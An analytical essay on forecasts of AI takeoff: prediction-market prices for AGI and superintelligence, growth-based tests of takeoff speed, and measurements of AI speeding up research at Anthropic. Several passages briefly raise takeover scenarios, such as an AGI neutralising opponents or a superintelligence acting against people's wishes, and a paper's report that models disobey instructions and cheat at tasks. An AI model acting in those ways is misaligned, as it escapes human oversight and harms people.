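RemNi's markets have attracted more people. The market on AGI before 2028 had 305 traders in May 2026, and the one on superintelligence before 2031 had 63 in April 2025. Even so, the price of superintelligence before 2030 ranged from 16% to 24% across three lists that month. The lowest price was in the list in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*. An error of eight points is large relative to the bound, which is only 19 points.

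Manifold defends its accuracy by saying that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. Its record, like that of Metaculus, does not yet show whether forecasts of what happens after AGI are accurate.

Resolving RemNi's markets is a more serious problem, because RemNi deleted the account and left nobody to interpret the definitions. A moderator called dreev, who disclosed that he was betting heavily against AGI in the next few years, suggested copying a market based on a long Turing test, or counting a system as AGI once it could replace a remote worker. Several traders objected that both were weaker than the original text, which requires quick learning from experience. Others discussed cancelling the markets and returning everyone's stakes, but one trader warned that people would lose profits they had made years earlier.

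In November 2025 another moderator tied the AGI series to dreev's Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If dreev's market resolves to no for a given year and all earlier ones, so does the matching AGI market. If it resolves to yes, the moderators will look at the details. The definition of AGI in dreev's market was still unfinished, and he asked people not to trade until it was settled, though he was betting himself. One trader sold their position because of the judgement calls. Dreev replied that trust in a market's creator matters more than whether the creator trades, and he promised to explain his reasoning and hand over the final decision if necessary.

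The moderators have postponed the problem for superintelligence. In a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, dreev described superintelligence as "incomprehensible machine gods" that people would recognise on sight, because either everyone would die or death would be cured. A trader replied that the written definition is clearly easier to meet. This disagreement affects the implied interval between AGI and superintelligence, because an AI that could replace most remote workers might arrive many years before one that fit dreev's description, even if AI met the written definition of superintelligence soon after AGI. Part of the difference between the two price series could therefore reflect what traders expect moderators to decide.

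The long wait for a payout also distorts prices. Suppose a trader in April 2025 could earn 5% a year on other bets. A "no" share on superintelligence arriving before 2031 would pay one unit almost six years later, so the trader would value it at only about 0.76 units, even if they were certain to win. They would stop buying at that price, and the "yes" price could stay at 24% even if nobody believed superintelligence would arrive by then. The problem is extreme in Manifold's *ASI when? and What Civilization in year 3000?*, where no trader can expect to live long enough to collect, and eight of the twelve outcomes were all priced at 3%.

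Traders don't have to hold their shares until the market resolves, because they can sell once others agree with them. The site could also lend them currency against their shares, which they could use for other bets. But selling early helps only if opinion changes soon. Someone who is right about 2031 but expects no one else to agree before 2030 still has a reason to bet elsewhere.

The other incentive problem is that a winning bet may be worth little. On Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, a user offered to judge personally whether a system was superintelligent, and a commenter replied that the superintelligence would already have killed them. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody collects, and if it makes everyone rich, the winnings may hardly matter. A "yes" share pays only in those futures, so traders will pay less for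 it than their probability justifies.

If money would be worth less after superintelligence arrives, the market price could be well below what traders believe the probability to be. A trader who gives superintelligence a probability of p, and expects a unit of currency to be worth v times as much if it arrives as if it does not, should stop buying "yes" shares when the price reaches pv / (pv + 1 − p). If v is one half, a price of 41% reflects a belief of 58%. Using 58% and leaving the AGI price at 60% would lower the minimum chance of an interval longer than two years from 19% to 2%. If tying up money for years instead keeps the superintelligence price too high, correcting that price would raise the minimum.

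This objection applies especially to the fast takeoff market, which pays "yes" only after major disruption within six months. Play money weakens the objection somewhat, because people who trade for enjoyment or reputation never expected to buy much with their winnings. Traders can also sell at a profit before superintelligence arrives, while ordinary life continues. But the buyer must either expect the currency to keep its value or resell in time, and a fast takeoff would leave only a few months to resell.

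## Questions that measure takeoff by economic growth

Forecasters can also judge the speed of takeoff by its effect on the economy. Statisticians already estimate world output every year, so nobody has to rule on whether a system is superintelligent. In the best-known test of this kind, proposed by Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

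Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. The test is therefore whether the economy spends four years at nearly seven times its present growth rate before it reaches more than thirty times that rate. A takeoff that counts as slow can still be quick by ordinary standards. For example, output could double between 2036 and 2040 and double again by 2041.

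Alexander explains that the order matters because, if growth rises in stages, people will see that something enormous is under way before the most dangerous systems exist. If growth jumps straight to the top rate, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is decades away when it arrives.

### The doubling test on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* uses Christiano's wording. It opened on 29 March 2018 and is scheduled to resolve at the start of 2050. In April 2025 the community prediction for a slow takeoff was 57%, with quartiles of 40% and 65% and 221 forecasters. In October 2025 it was still 57%, with 222 forecasters. One new forecaster in six months suggests that few people are paying attention to the question, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence of a settled view.

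The title does not cover a world in which output never doubles in a single year. In a related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked for the chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. In October 2025 the forecast was 43%, with 92 forecasters. A one-year doubling would also count as a four-year doubling unless output fell in the other three years. The 43% therefore covers both fast and slow takeoffs, and the remaining 57% is the chance of neither by 2050.

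The forecasts fit together best if people answer Christiano's test only for worlds in which a doubling occurs. If a world without any doubling counted as "yes", the answer should be at least 57% plus the chance of a slow takeoff, but the actual figure would leave nothing for a slow takeoff. If such a world counted as "no", the answer could not exceed 43%, which is below the actual figure. Ignoring the worlds without a doubling, as the best fit suggests, implies about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, 18% of a fast one and 57% of neither. This is an inference from two groups of different sizes, and the 43% is unstable, since it was 34% in autumn 2024.

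Christiano expects the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling of gross world product (9% growth a year) before a two-year doubling (41% a year). In September 2025, 45 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) gave this a 61% chance.

### Growth counted from AGI

The doubling test does not mention AGI, so it gives no information about how soon growth would rise after AGI. Three other Metaculus questions do mention AGI.

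The user nostramus opened Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* in 2021. It measures the time between AGI and the first year in which the world's real output is 25% above that of every previous year. Comparing output with every previous year, not just the last, excludes a rebound from a deep recession. The question's background cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that speeds up world growth tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Ten times today's growth of 2–3% a year is 20–30%, and 25% is the midpoint.

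A negative answer means that the growth comes before AGI. In October 2025 the lower quartile was −1.56, so forecasters saw a one-in-four chance that the year of 25% growth would come more than a year and a half before AGI. Linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median gives about a one-in-three chance of a negative answer. The growth could come first if specialised AI systems and robots transformed production before any single system met all the AGI criteria.

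Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) is about the growth rate itself. The last of the three, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020), is about whether growth reaches 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. Matthew Barnett wrote it, as well as the oracle question. In a report, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the same 30% threshold to define explosive growth. It argues that AI could restore an old feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, and more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Models of recent growth give a similar result once machines can substitute for workers, because capital can then accumulate without running short of labour.

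| Forecast | Reading | Median or probability | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from AGI to output 25% above every earlier year | Early 2025 | 3.96 | −1.94 to 14.75 | 63 |
| | October 2025 | 3.4 | −1.56 to 13.9 | 65 |
| | July 2026 | 3.35 | – | 69 |
| World growth five years after AGI | June 2025 | 9.45% | 3.91% to 23.3% | 32 |
| | October 2025 | 8.61% | 3.54% to 19.2% | 33 |
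| Growth of 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI | Autumn 2024 | 57% | – | 165 |
| | October 2025 | 58% | – | 174 |

### Whether the growth forecasts fit together

The first two forecasts look hard to reconcile. One has growth reaching 25% about three and a half years after AGI, and the other has it below 9% at the five-year mark. Whether they conflict depends on what "average annual" growth means in the second question, whose title can be read two ways.

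Suppose it means growth in the fifth year alone. In October 2025, the forecasts implied about a 54% chance that the first year of 25% growth would come no later than five years after AGI. But forecasters gave only a 25% chance that fifth-year growth would exceed 19.2%. Together, these forecasts would imply at least a 29% chance that growth reaches 25% and then falls back within a few years. Such a brief boom is possible if AI raises output once and growth slows after firms finish adopting it, but so high a probability would be strange if AI keeps improving.

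If the 8.61% is instead an average over the five years, output rises by 51% in that time. One year of 25% growth and four of just under 5% produce the same increase, so the two medians are compatible. Even if growth in the other four years were only 3%, the average would be about 7%. Interpolation gives roughly a 58% chance of an average at least that high, which is close to the 54%.

Two more forecasts on Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP on the year AGI is* (2020) agree with the five-year average. The first is for world output of $166 trillion in the year of AGI, or about $19,500 per person for a population of 8.5 billion. The second is for output of $30,400 per person five years later. If both figures are in the same year's dollars, output per person would grow by about 9% a year, but the second figure comes from only 17 forecasters.

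The forecasts also conflict somewhat on this reading. Forecasters give about a one-third chance of a year with 25% growth before AGI. If growth then stayed at that level, the five-year average would be 25% or more in at least a third of futures, but forecasters give only a one-quarter chance that it exceeds 19.2%. This eight-point gap is too small to mean much, because the forecasts come from groups of only 65 and 33 people.

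The forecast on Barnett's question is easier to reconcile with the others. The others give a probability of a little over 75% that the economy will grow by at least 25% in a single year, either before AGI or within 15 years after it. The forecast on Barnett's question is 58%, and it should be lower because the threshold is 30% growth and years before AGI do not count.

The forecast date of the first year with output 30% above its earlier peak conflicts with all this less than the medians suggest. In October 2025, Metaculus had the median at January 2055, more than 21 years after its median for general AI. But forecasters gave a 75% chance to general AI by June 2045 and a 50% chance to the growth year by January 2055, which implies at least a 25% chance of a gap of more than nine and a half years. The direct forecast for 25% growth already gives about a 35% chance to a gap that long.

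### Why Christiano expects growth to rise in stages

Christiano argues that before anyone can build incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build less powerful AI that is already worth a great deal. If an investor would pay a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, somebody six months earlier should have been willing to pay half as much for one that could transform the economy. He also expects the speed of adoption to increase gradually, because firms are slow to deploy current AI and would be quick to deploy very powerful AI, so systems in between should spread at an intermediate speed. Alexander reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, which makes him somewhat more confident of a slow one than the Metaculus forecasters.

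The economic record mostly supports him. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, and there is no sign that it had previously doubled within 24,000 years. No later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, broke the pattern.

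The early cases matter because the older one coincides with the start of agriculture, perhaps the closest parallel to a new kind of economy, but they rest on very poor data. Kokotajlo used a Wikipedia table that draws mostly on a single historical dataset and has few entries for the earliest period. He had to infer from a slow growth rate that there was no 24,000-year doubling, and he describes that case as less clear. The record shows that a break in the pattern would be rare but can't rule one out.

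### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the test in 2021. Yudkowsky's main expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. On his view, the four-year test requires several things to happen in order:

- researchers build AI that is useful enough to double the world economy but not general enough to grow into a superintelligence;
- businesses around the world adopt it despite regulation, bureaucracy and their own reluctance;
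- output then doubles over four years, during which no company builds a more general system that ends the process.

A slow takeoff needs every step to happen, so it may be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all of them happening would be 34%. Yudkowsky thinks the second step is especially unlikely. He points out that open borders and more housing could already raise output enormously, but laws prevent both. He expects laws to hold back AI builders too. Faster vaccine design adds little when approval takes most of the time. A superintelligence acting against people's wishes would not wait for approval, so the last jump could happen even if every useful product before it was still waiting.

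He also rejects the idea that a slightly weaker system must have only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will work directly on making their systems useful and should find the easy improvements early. Alexander thinks this reply weakens the comparison considerably. It is a weaker response to the point about regulation, because a company can make its product more useful without getting permission to sell it.

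The two sides also disagree about what would count as output. Yudkowsky allows that an AI converting the solar system to its own use within days might qualify as a one-year doubling, but no statistical office would be there to record it. Forecasters who expect that future, like Manifold's traders, have little to gain from being right, so the Metaculus figure may understate how many people hold his view.

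### Output that lags behind events

Kokotajlo's criticism is broader, because it applies even if Christiano is right about growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to happen.

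He gives several reasons why growth could come second. Doubling world output means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, all of which takes years. Gaining control of a political faction might take much less time and need only one system that costs a million dollars a day to run, while automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers. Rival powers could also keep their best systems off the market, leaving output flat while military capabilities changed.

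The test can therefore classify a slow takeoff as fast, or a fast one as slow. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves gradually and alarms everyone, but adoption takes so long that growth later leaps from 3% to 300%. This would count as fast even though people had years of warning. In another, a government requisitions computing centres and quickly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI neutralises its opponents at once, but is too expensive to change the economy for some time. This takeoff counts as slow because output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

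Gradual progress can also fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part begins at 1% of output and quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by 6%, 14%, 42% and 113% in successive years. It more than doubles in the fourth year but rises by only 79% over the four years before that. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the growth rate of the AI part never changes.

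Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker than his scenarios. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, long before world growth took off around 1850, so he suggests that the decisive events came before the growth. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

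In the Metaculus medians, economic output also lags behind AI. The median for superintelligence is 28.1 months after weak AGI, which would be about a year before the 25% growth year if both questions counted from the same system. They probably don't, and the difference between two medians is not a forecast of the gap. Still, someone who accepted both figures and waited for growth to signal a takeoff would expect to notice it only after superintelligence existed.

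### A bet on US growth

Kokotajlo agreed with the commenter that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first. A bet from August 2026 takes that approach. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000.

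Those odds break even at a probability of 20%, so MacAskill's side should believe that the chance is higher and Moll's side that it is lower. The terms exclude rebounds from recessions, count only humans in the population and adjust the payments for inflation. They do not require AGI, or even that AI causes the growth.

The Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 imply a higher chance of fast growth than these odds do. They gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by 30% in a single year by December 2035. The bet ends two years earlier, but 15% growth in one rich country is much easier to reach, so a forecaster who believed the Metaculus figure would probably have taken MacAskill's side.

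## Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasts of research speedups concern how AI changes work at the laboratories that build it. Bets on growth pay out only later, after AI has changed the economy. A research speedup is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it. If superintelligence is D years away at the old pace and research runs m times faster, it takes D/m years to arrive.

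Forecasts of the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence can't show how much acceleration forecasters expect, because a short interval may also reflect a belief that superintelligence is not far beyond weak AGI. Suppose ten years of ordinary progress separate the two. To cover that distance in 34.5 months, one of the recent Metaculus medians, research would have to average about 3.5 times its ordinary speed. It would have to average about 13 times its ordinary speed at the same forecast's lower quartile of 9.4 months, and would need no speedup at the upper quartile of 124 months. If the distance were only three years of ordinary progress, even the median would require almost no speedup.

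Estimates of D are rough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in its model of a software-driven takeoff that 6 to 16 years' worth of progress remains between the full automation of AI research and the effective limits of better software. It counts one year as a tenfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If superintelligence required all of that progress, reaching it in 34.5 months would take an average speedup of 2.1 to 5.6. But superintelligence might come well before the limits, and Forethought's estimate starts from full automation of AI research, which the weak AGI tests do not require.

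### Rising speedups and bottlenecks

Ten years of ordinary progress would take nearly six years at a constant speedup of 1.7. If the speedup began at 1.7 and doubled every year, the same progress would take about 28 months, and by the end research would run at more than eight times the old pace. The 28-month figure happens to match the newest Metaculus median, but the ten years and the yearly doubling are only illustrative assumptions.

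Better AI can contribute more to AI research, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first. Forethought explains in a separate analysis that progress accelerates if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it does not.

In a September 2026 paper from the University of Cambridge, 22 researchers, including some at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, calculate that with AI's help, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). If the speedup rose exponentially from 1 to 10 over that time and then stayed at 10, ten years of ordinary progress would take about 23 months.

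The same researchers list several things that could slow AI progress. Models still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and a large model takes three months or more to train. Only four three-month training runs fit in a year if they are done in a row, so for progress to be ten times faster, each new model would have to improve on the last by as much as models used to improve in two and a half years.

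Experiments could be an even tighter limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, because finding better algorithms often means running expensive tests.

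If a share b of the work continues at the old speed and every result depends on it, this bottleneck limits the overall speedup to 1/b, even if AI does the rest instantly. An average speedup of 3.5 is possible only if no more than 29% of the work stays at the old speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's increased output of code. If half of the original work isn't coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding alone can at most double the useful output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and researchers may find ways around a bottleneck, such as running smaller experiments.

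Experts disagree about how much laboratories' use of AI matters in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on automated AI research, describes some observers who think this use is leading to full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Questions for forecasters

The most precise forecast of a research speedup comes from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would rise at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

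This amounts to a threefold acceleration sustained for two years. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold in each of the two years to qualify. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

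Survey participants also estimated how likely the threefold acceleration would be if AI reached certain capabilities. If tests showed AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median probability was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts considered the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

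These forecasts are the closest to the inputs required for the interval calculation, but their dates limit their use. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by the beginning of 2027, and the newest Metaculus median for weak AGI is September 2027. The 20% forecast therefore mostly concerns an acceleration that begins before weak AGI. The deadline may also explain why success at month-long projects barely changed the experts' median. If AI reached that level late in 2027, the two years of fast research would already have to be well under way to end before 2029.

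There were so few participants that either median could have moved if a couple of them had answered differently, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel from November and December 2025. Panelists forecast signs of faster AI research, but the results include no speedup factor.

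- The median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
- The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025.
- On when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each report a value of $10 billion or more, the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

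OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% score soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. The improvement was smaller than the percentage suggests, because GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three. The panel still clearly underestimated near-term progress, though a coding score is weak evidence of how fast research advances. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the same panel's AGI dates, but an AGI date and a coding score from different surveys cannot be combined into a forecast of research speed after AGI.

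The nearest Metaculus question, *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025), is much narrower. It is about how AI tools change the time developers need for a task in METR's second study of the subject. It opened in November 2025 and had one forecaster in its first days, before the site revealed any estimate. Manifold's market on an intelligence explosion before 2035 is about AI speeding up AI research, but its 59% probability can't be converted into a value of m.

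The first METR study is a reason for caution about such forecasts. Experts expected AI tools to cut developers' time by 38% to 39%, a speedup of about 1.6 times, according to the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown. The developers themselves expected to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer.

None of these questions measures the size of the speedup in the years after AGI. Measuring it would take a conditional question, such as how fast research will advance in the second year after weak AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives two reasons why prediction markets have been slow to try such questions. Conditional markets must refund everyone if the condition never comes true, and they attract fewer customers than sports betting. Without such a question, someone who expects superintelligence 30 months after weak AGI could be expecting either five years of ordinary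 progress at double speed or twenty-five years of it at ten times the speed. If the speedup failed to happen, the interval would lengthen to five years in the first case and twenty-five in the second.

### Measurements in 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives an outside estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, a leading laboratory and the developer of the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks there, interviewed staff, and had access to internal data and results for unreleased models. In the published report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

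Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

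The main numerical evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to the assessment, as reported in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.7 times. This fits the index, which puts the pace at 1.9 times the old one, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, and adding that to the old pace of 1 gives 1.72. The group's takeoff model also predicts how soon superintelligence follows.

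| Measure at Anthropic | Speedup | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of model improvement, October 2026 | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index under other assumptions about difficulty | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Part due to AI, as the AI Futures Project calculates it | 1.7 | – |
| Individual work, in informal staff polls | up to 12 | – |

Few forecasters had expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-caused speedup of 1.7 or more by November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In METR's first study, however, experts had overestimated how much AI would help developers.

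Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a 2027 arrival a little below 50%.

A steady speedup of 2 would fit less than six years of ordinary progress into 34.5 months, compared with ten years at the original example's average speedup of 3.5. For superintelligence to arrive in that time, the speedup would have to keep growing after weak AGI, or superintelligence would have to require less progress than the example assumes. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the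 assessment.

According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a November letter that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was overseeing almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

These figures do not convert directly into a speedup. If AI took over 26% of a fixed workload and needed no human time for it, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as fast. Time spent supervising the AI would reduce that gain, and AI help with the other 74% would increase it. The six days of AI work might also include failed attempts or experiments that nobody would have run if people had to do them.

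### Why a speedup is hard to settle

Resolving a yes/no question on whether AI has doubled the pace of research requires an estimate of the pace without AI. There is no laboratory working without AI to compare with, so METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal trend had been 20 index points a year instead of 15, the rise to 29 points a year would be a speedup of 1.45 times, not 1.9. Researchers also used AI during the earlier period, so the earlier pace doesn't show how fast research would have gone without it.

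AI may not be the only cause of the acceleration, since staff, data and algorithms can change while AI tools improve. METR thought other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The AI speedup would be 1.9 if AI caused all of the increase in the index and 1.45 if it caused half, so a question with a threshold of 1.5 could resolve either way on the same data.

Asking researchers does not solve this. Anthropic's staff polls were quick votes on a messaging system, and METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and wording. Previous METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

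Benchmarks are easier to check, but an index of tasks with verifiable answers may overstate progress on research that requires judgement. The tests also need replacing as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The pilot survey relied on an imaginary panel of experts to compare the economic value of old and new models. This makes the target clear to forecasters, but a platform would have to convene a real panel to resolve the question.

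Most of the necessary data also belong to the companies. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement.

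A platform could avoid having to determine what caused a speedup by asking only whether a published index will rise twice as fast as it did in a stated earlier period. The answer would still give a value for m in the interval calculation, which depends on the total pace of progress, whatever its cause. However, public results could be out of date because companies use their best models internally for months before release. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen.

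## Do the interval forecasts fit the platforms' own AGI dates?

An interval forecast cannot yet be checked against events, but it can be checked for coherence with other forecasts on the same site. Forecasts are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If two forecasts are incoherent, at least one is wrong, whatever happens with AI. Coherent forecasts can also be wrong, so passing this check is little evidence that they are accurate.

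Forum users noticed years ago that Metaculus's interval forecasts did not seem to fit its AGI dates. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* contains a puzzled remark that Metaculus put general AI in 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about 10 months after the first AGI. A reply said that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice before and that it still had not corrected itself. Another post, *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, compared a 57-month gap between the two AGI medians with an interval forecast of 25.8 months.

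### Superintelligence before general AI

The simplest check is to add the median interval to the median date of weak AGI and compare the sum with the median date of general AI. The sums in the table are calculations from the published medians, not Metaculus forecasts.

| Reading | Weak AGI | Interval, months | Sum | General AI | Sum is earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 42.2 | Apr 2031 | 31 Jul 2032 | 15 months |
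| August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 32.3 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2032 | 30 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 32.8 | Jul 2030 | Jun 2033 | 35 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 28.1 | Jan 2030 | 8 Nov 2030 | 10 months |

In every reading, superintelligence appears to arrive before general AI. The late 2024 row comes from the figures beside Anthony's weak AGI question, which showed all the medians together. The gap was widest in October 2025 and is less than a year in the newest figures, mainly because forecasters now expect general AI much sooner.

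The sums are a problem only if a superintelligent AI would also meet the general AI criteria. Superintelligence, as casens defined it, covers any task that people could do in 2021, at the level of the best humans, with up to seven days to learn. The general AI criteria compare with this as follows:

- Adversarial Turing test: an AI that matches the best therapists and entertainers should be able to pass for a person for two hours. It might have to slow down and make deliberate mistakes. A judge could also unmask it by requesting something its developers have trained it to refuse.
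- Model Ferrari: the criteria assume suitable robot hardware. An AI that plays sport at the top level, or designs a robot that does, should manage a model kit.
- Academic and professional questions: an AI as good as the best specialist in every subject should average 90%, unless the answer key contains many errors.
- Programming problems: these are at the level of a job interview, while the superintelligence definition requires professional-level software design.

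Two other conditions fit less well. The general AI criteria, in the copy that Manifold hosts, exclude a set of specialist subsystems grouped under one name, whereas a superintelligent AI may rely on specialist sub-agents that it designs. An AI that can design them on demand is arguably still one system that handles many problems, but a strict judge could disagree. The dating rules also differ, because general AI counts from the day the public can first read about the system and its abilities, while the interval ends when someone creates a superintelligent AI. A laboratory could therefore have a superintelligence in secret before anyone publicly describes a general AI. Going by the forecasts on uganda's question about secrecy, this could explain a gap of a few months, but hardly one of 35 months.

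Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* give a 76% chance that it is. The market's resolution depends on whether its creator would be comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI. If the traders are right, the general AI criteria are even further below superintelligence than they appear. Only seven people traded, so the argument from the criteria deserves more weight.

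If superintelligence can't come before general AI, the probability that it has arrived by any given date can't exceed the probability that general AI has. Each quartile of the superintelligence date must then fall on or after the same quartile for general AI. This test is sound but requires the full distribution of the superintelligence date, which the sum of two medians does not provide.

### What happens when the distributions are combined

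The difference between the median dates for weak AGI and superintelligence need not equal the median interval. According to a reply to *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, this holds even if the same people answered all three questions with consistent beliefs. Both the weak AGI date and the interval have long upper tails. Either a very late AGI date or a very long interval is enough to make superintelligence late, so the median superintelligence date usually falls later than the median AGI date plus the median interval.

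If W is the date of weak AGI, T the interval and S the date of superintelligence, then S = W + T. When the interval does not depend on the AGI date, the probability of superintelligence by time t is

P(S ≤ t) = ∫ P(T ≤ t − w) f(w) dw

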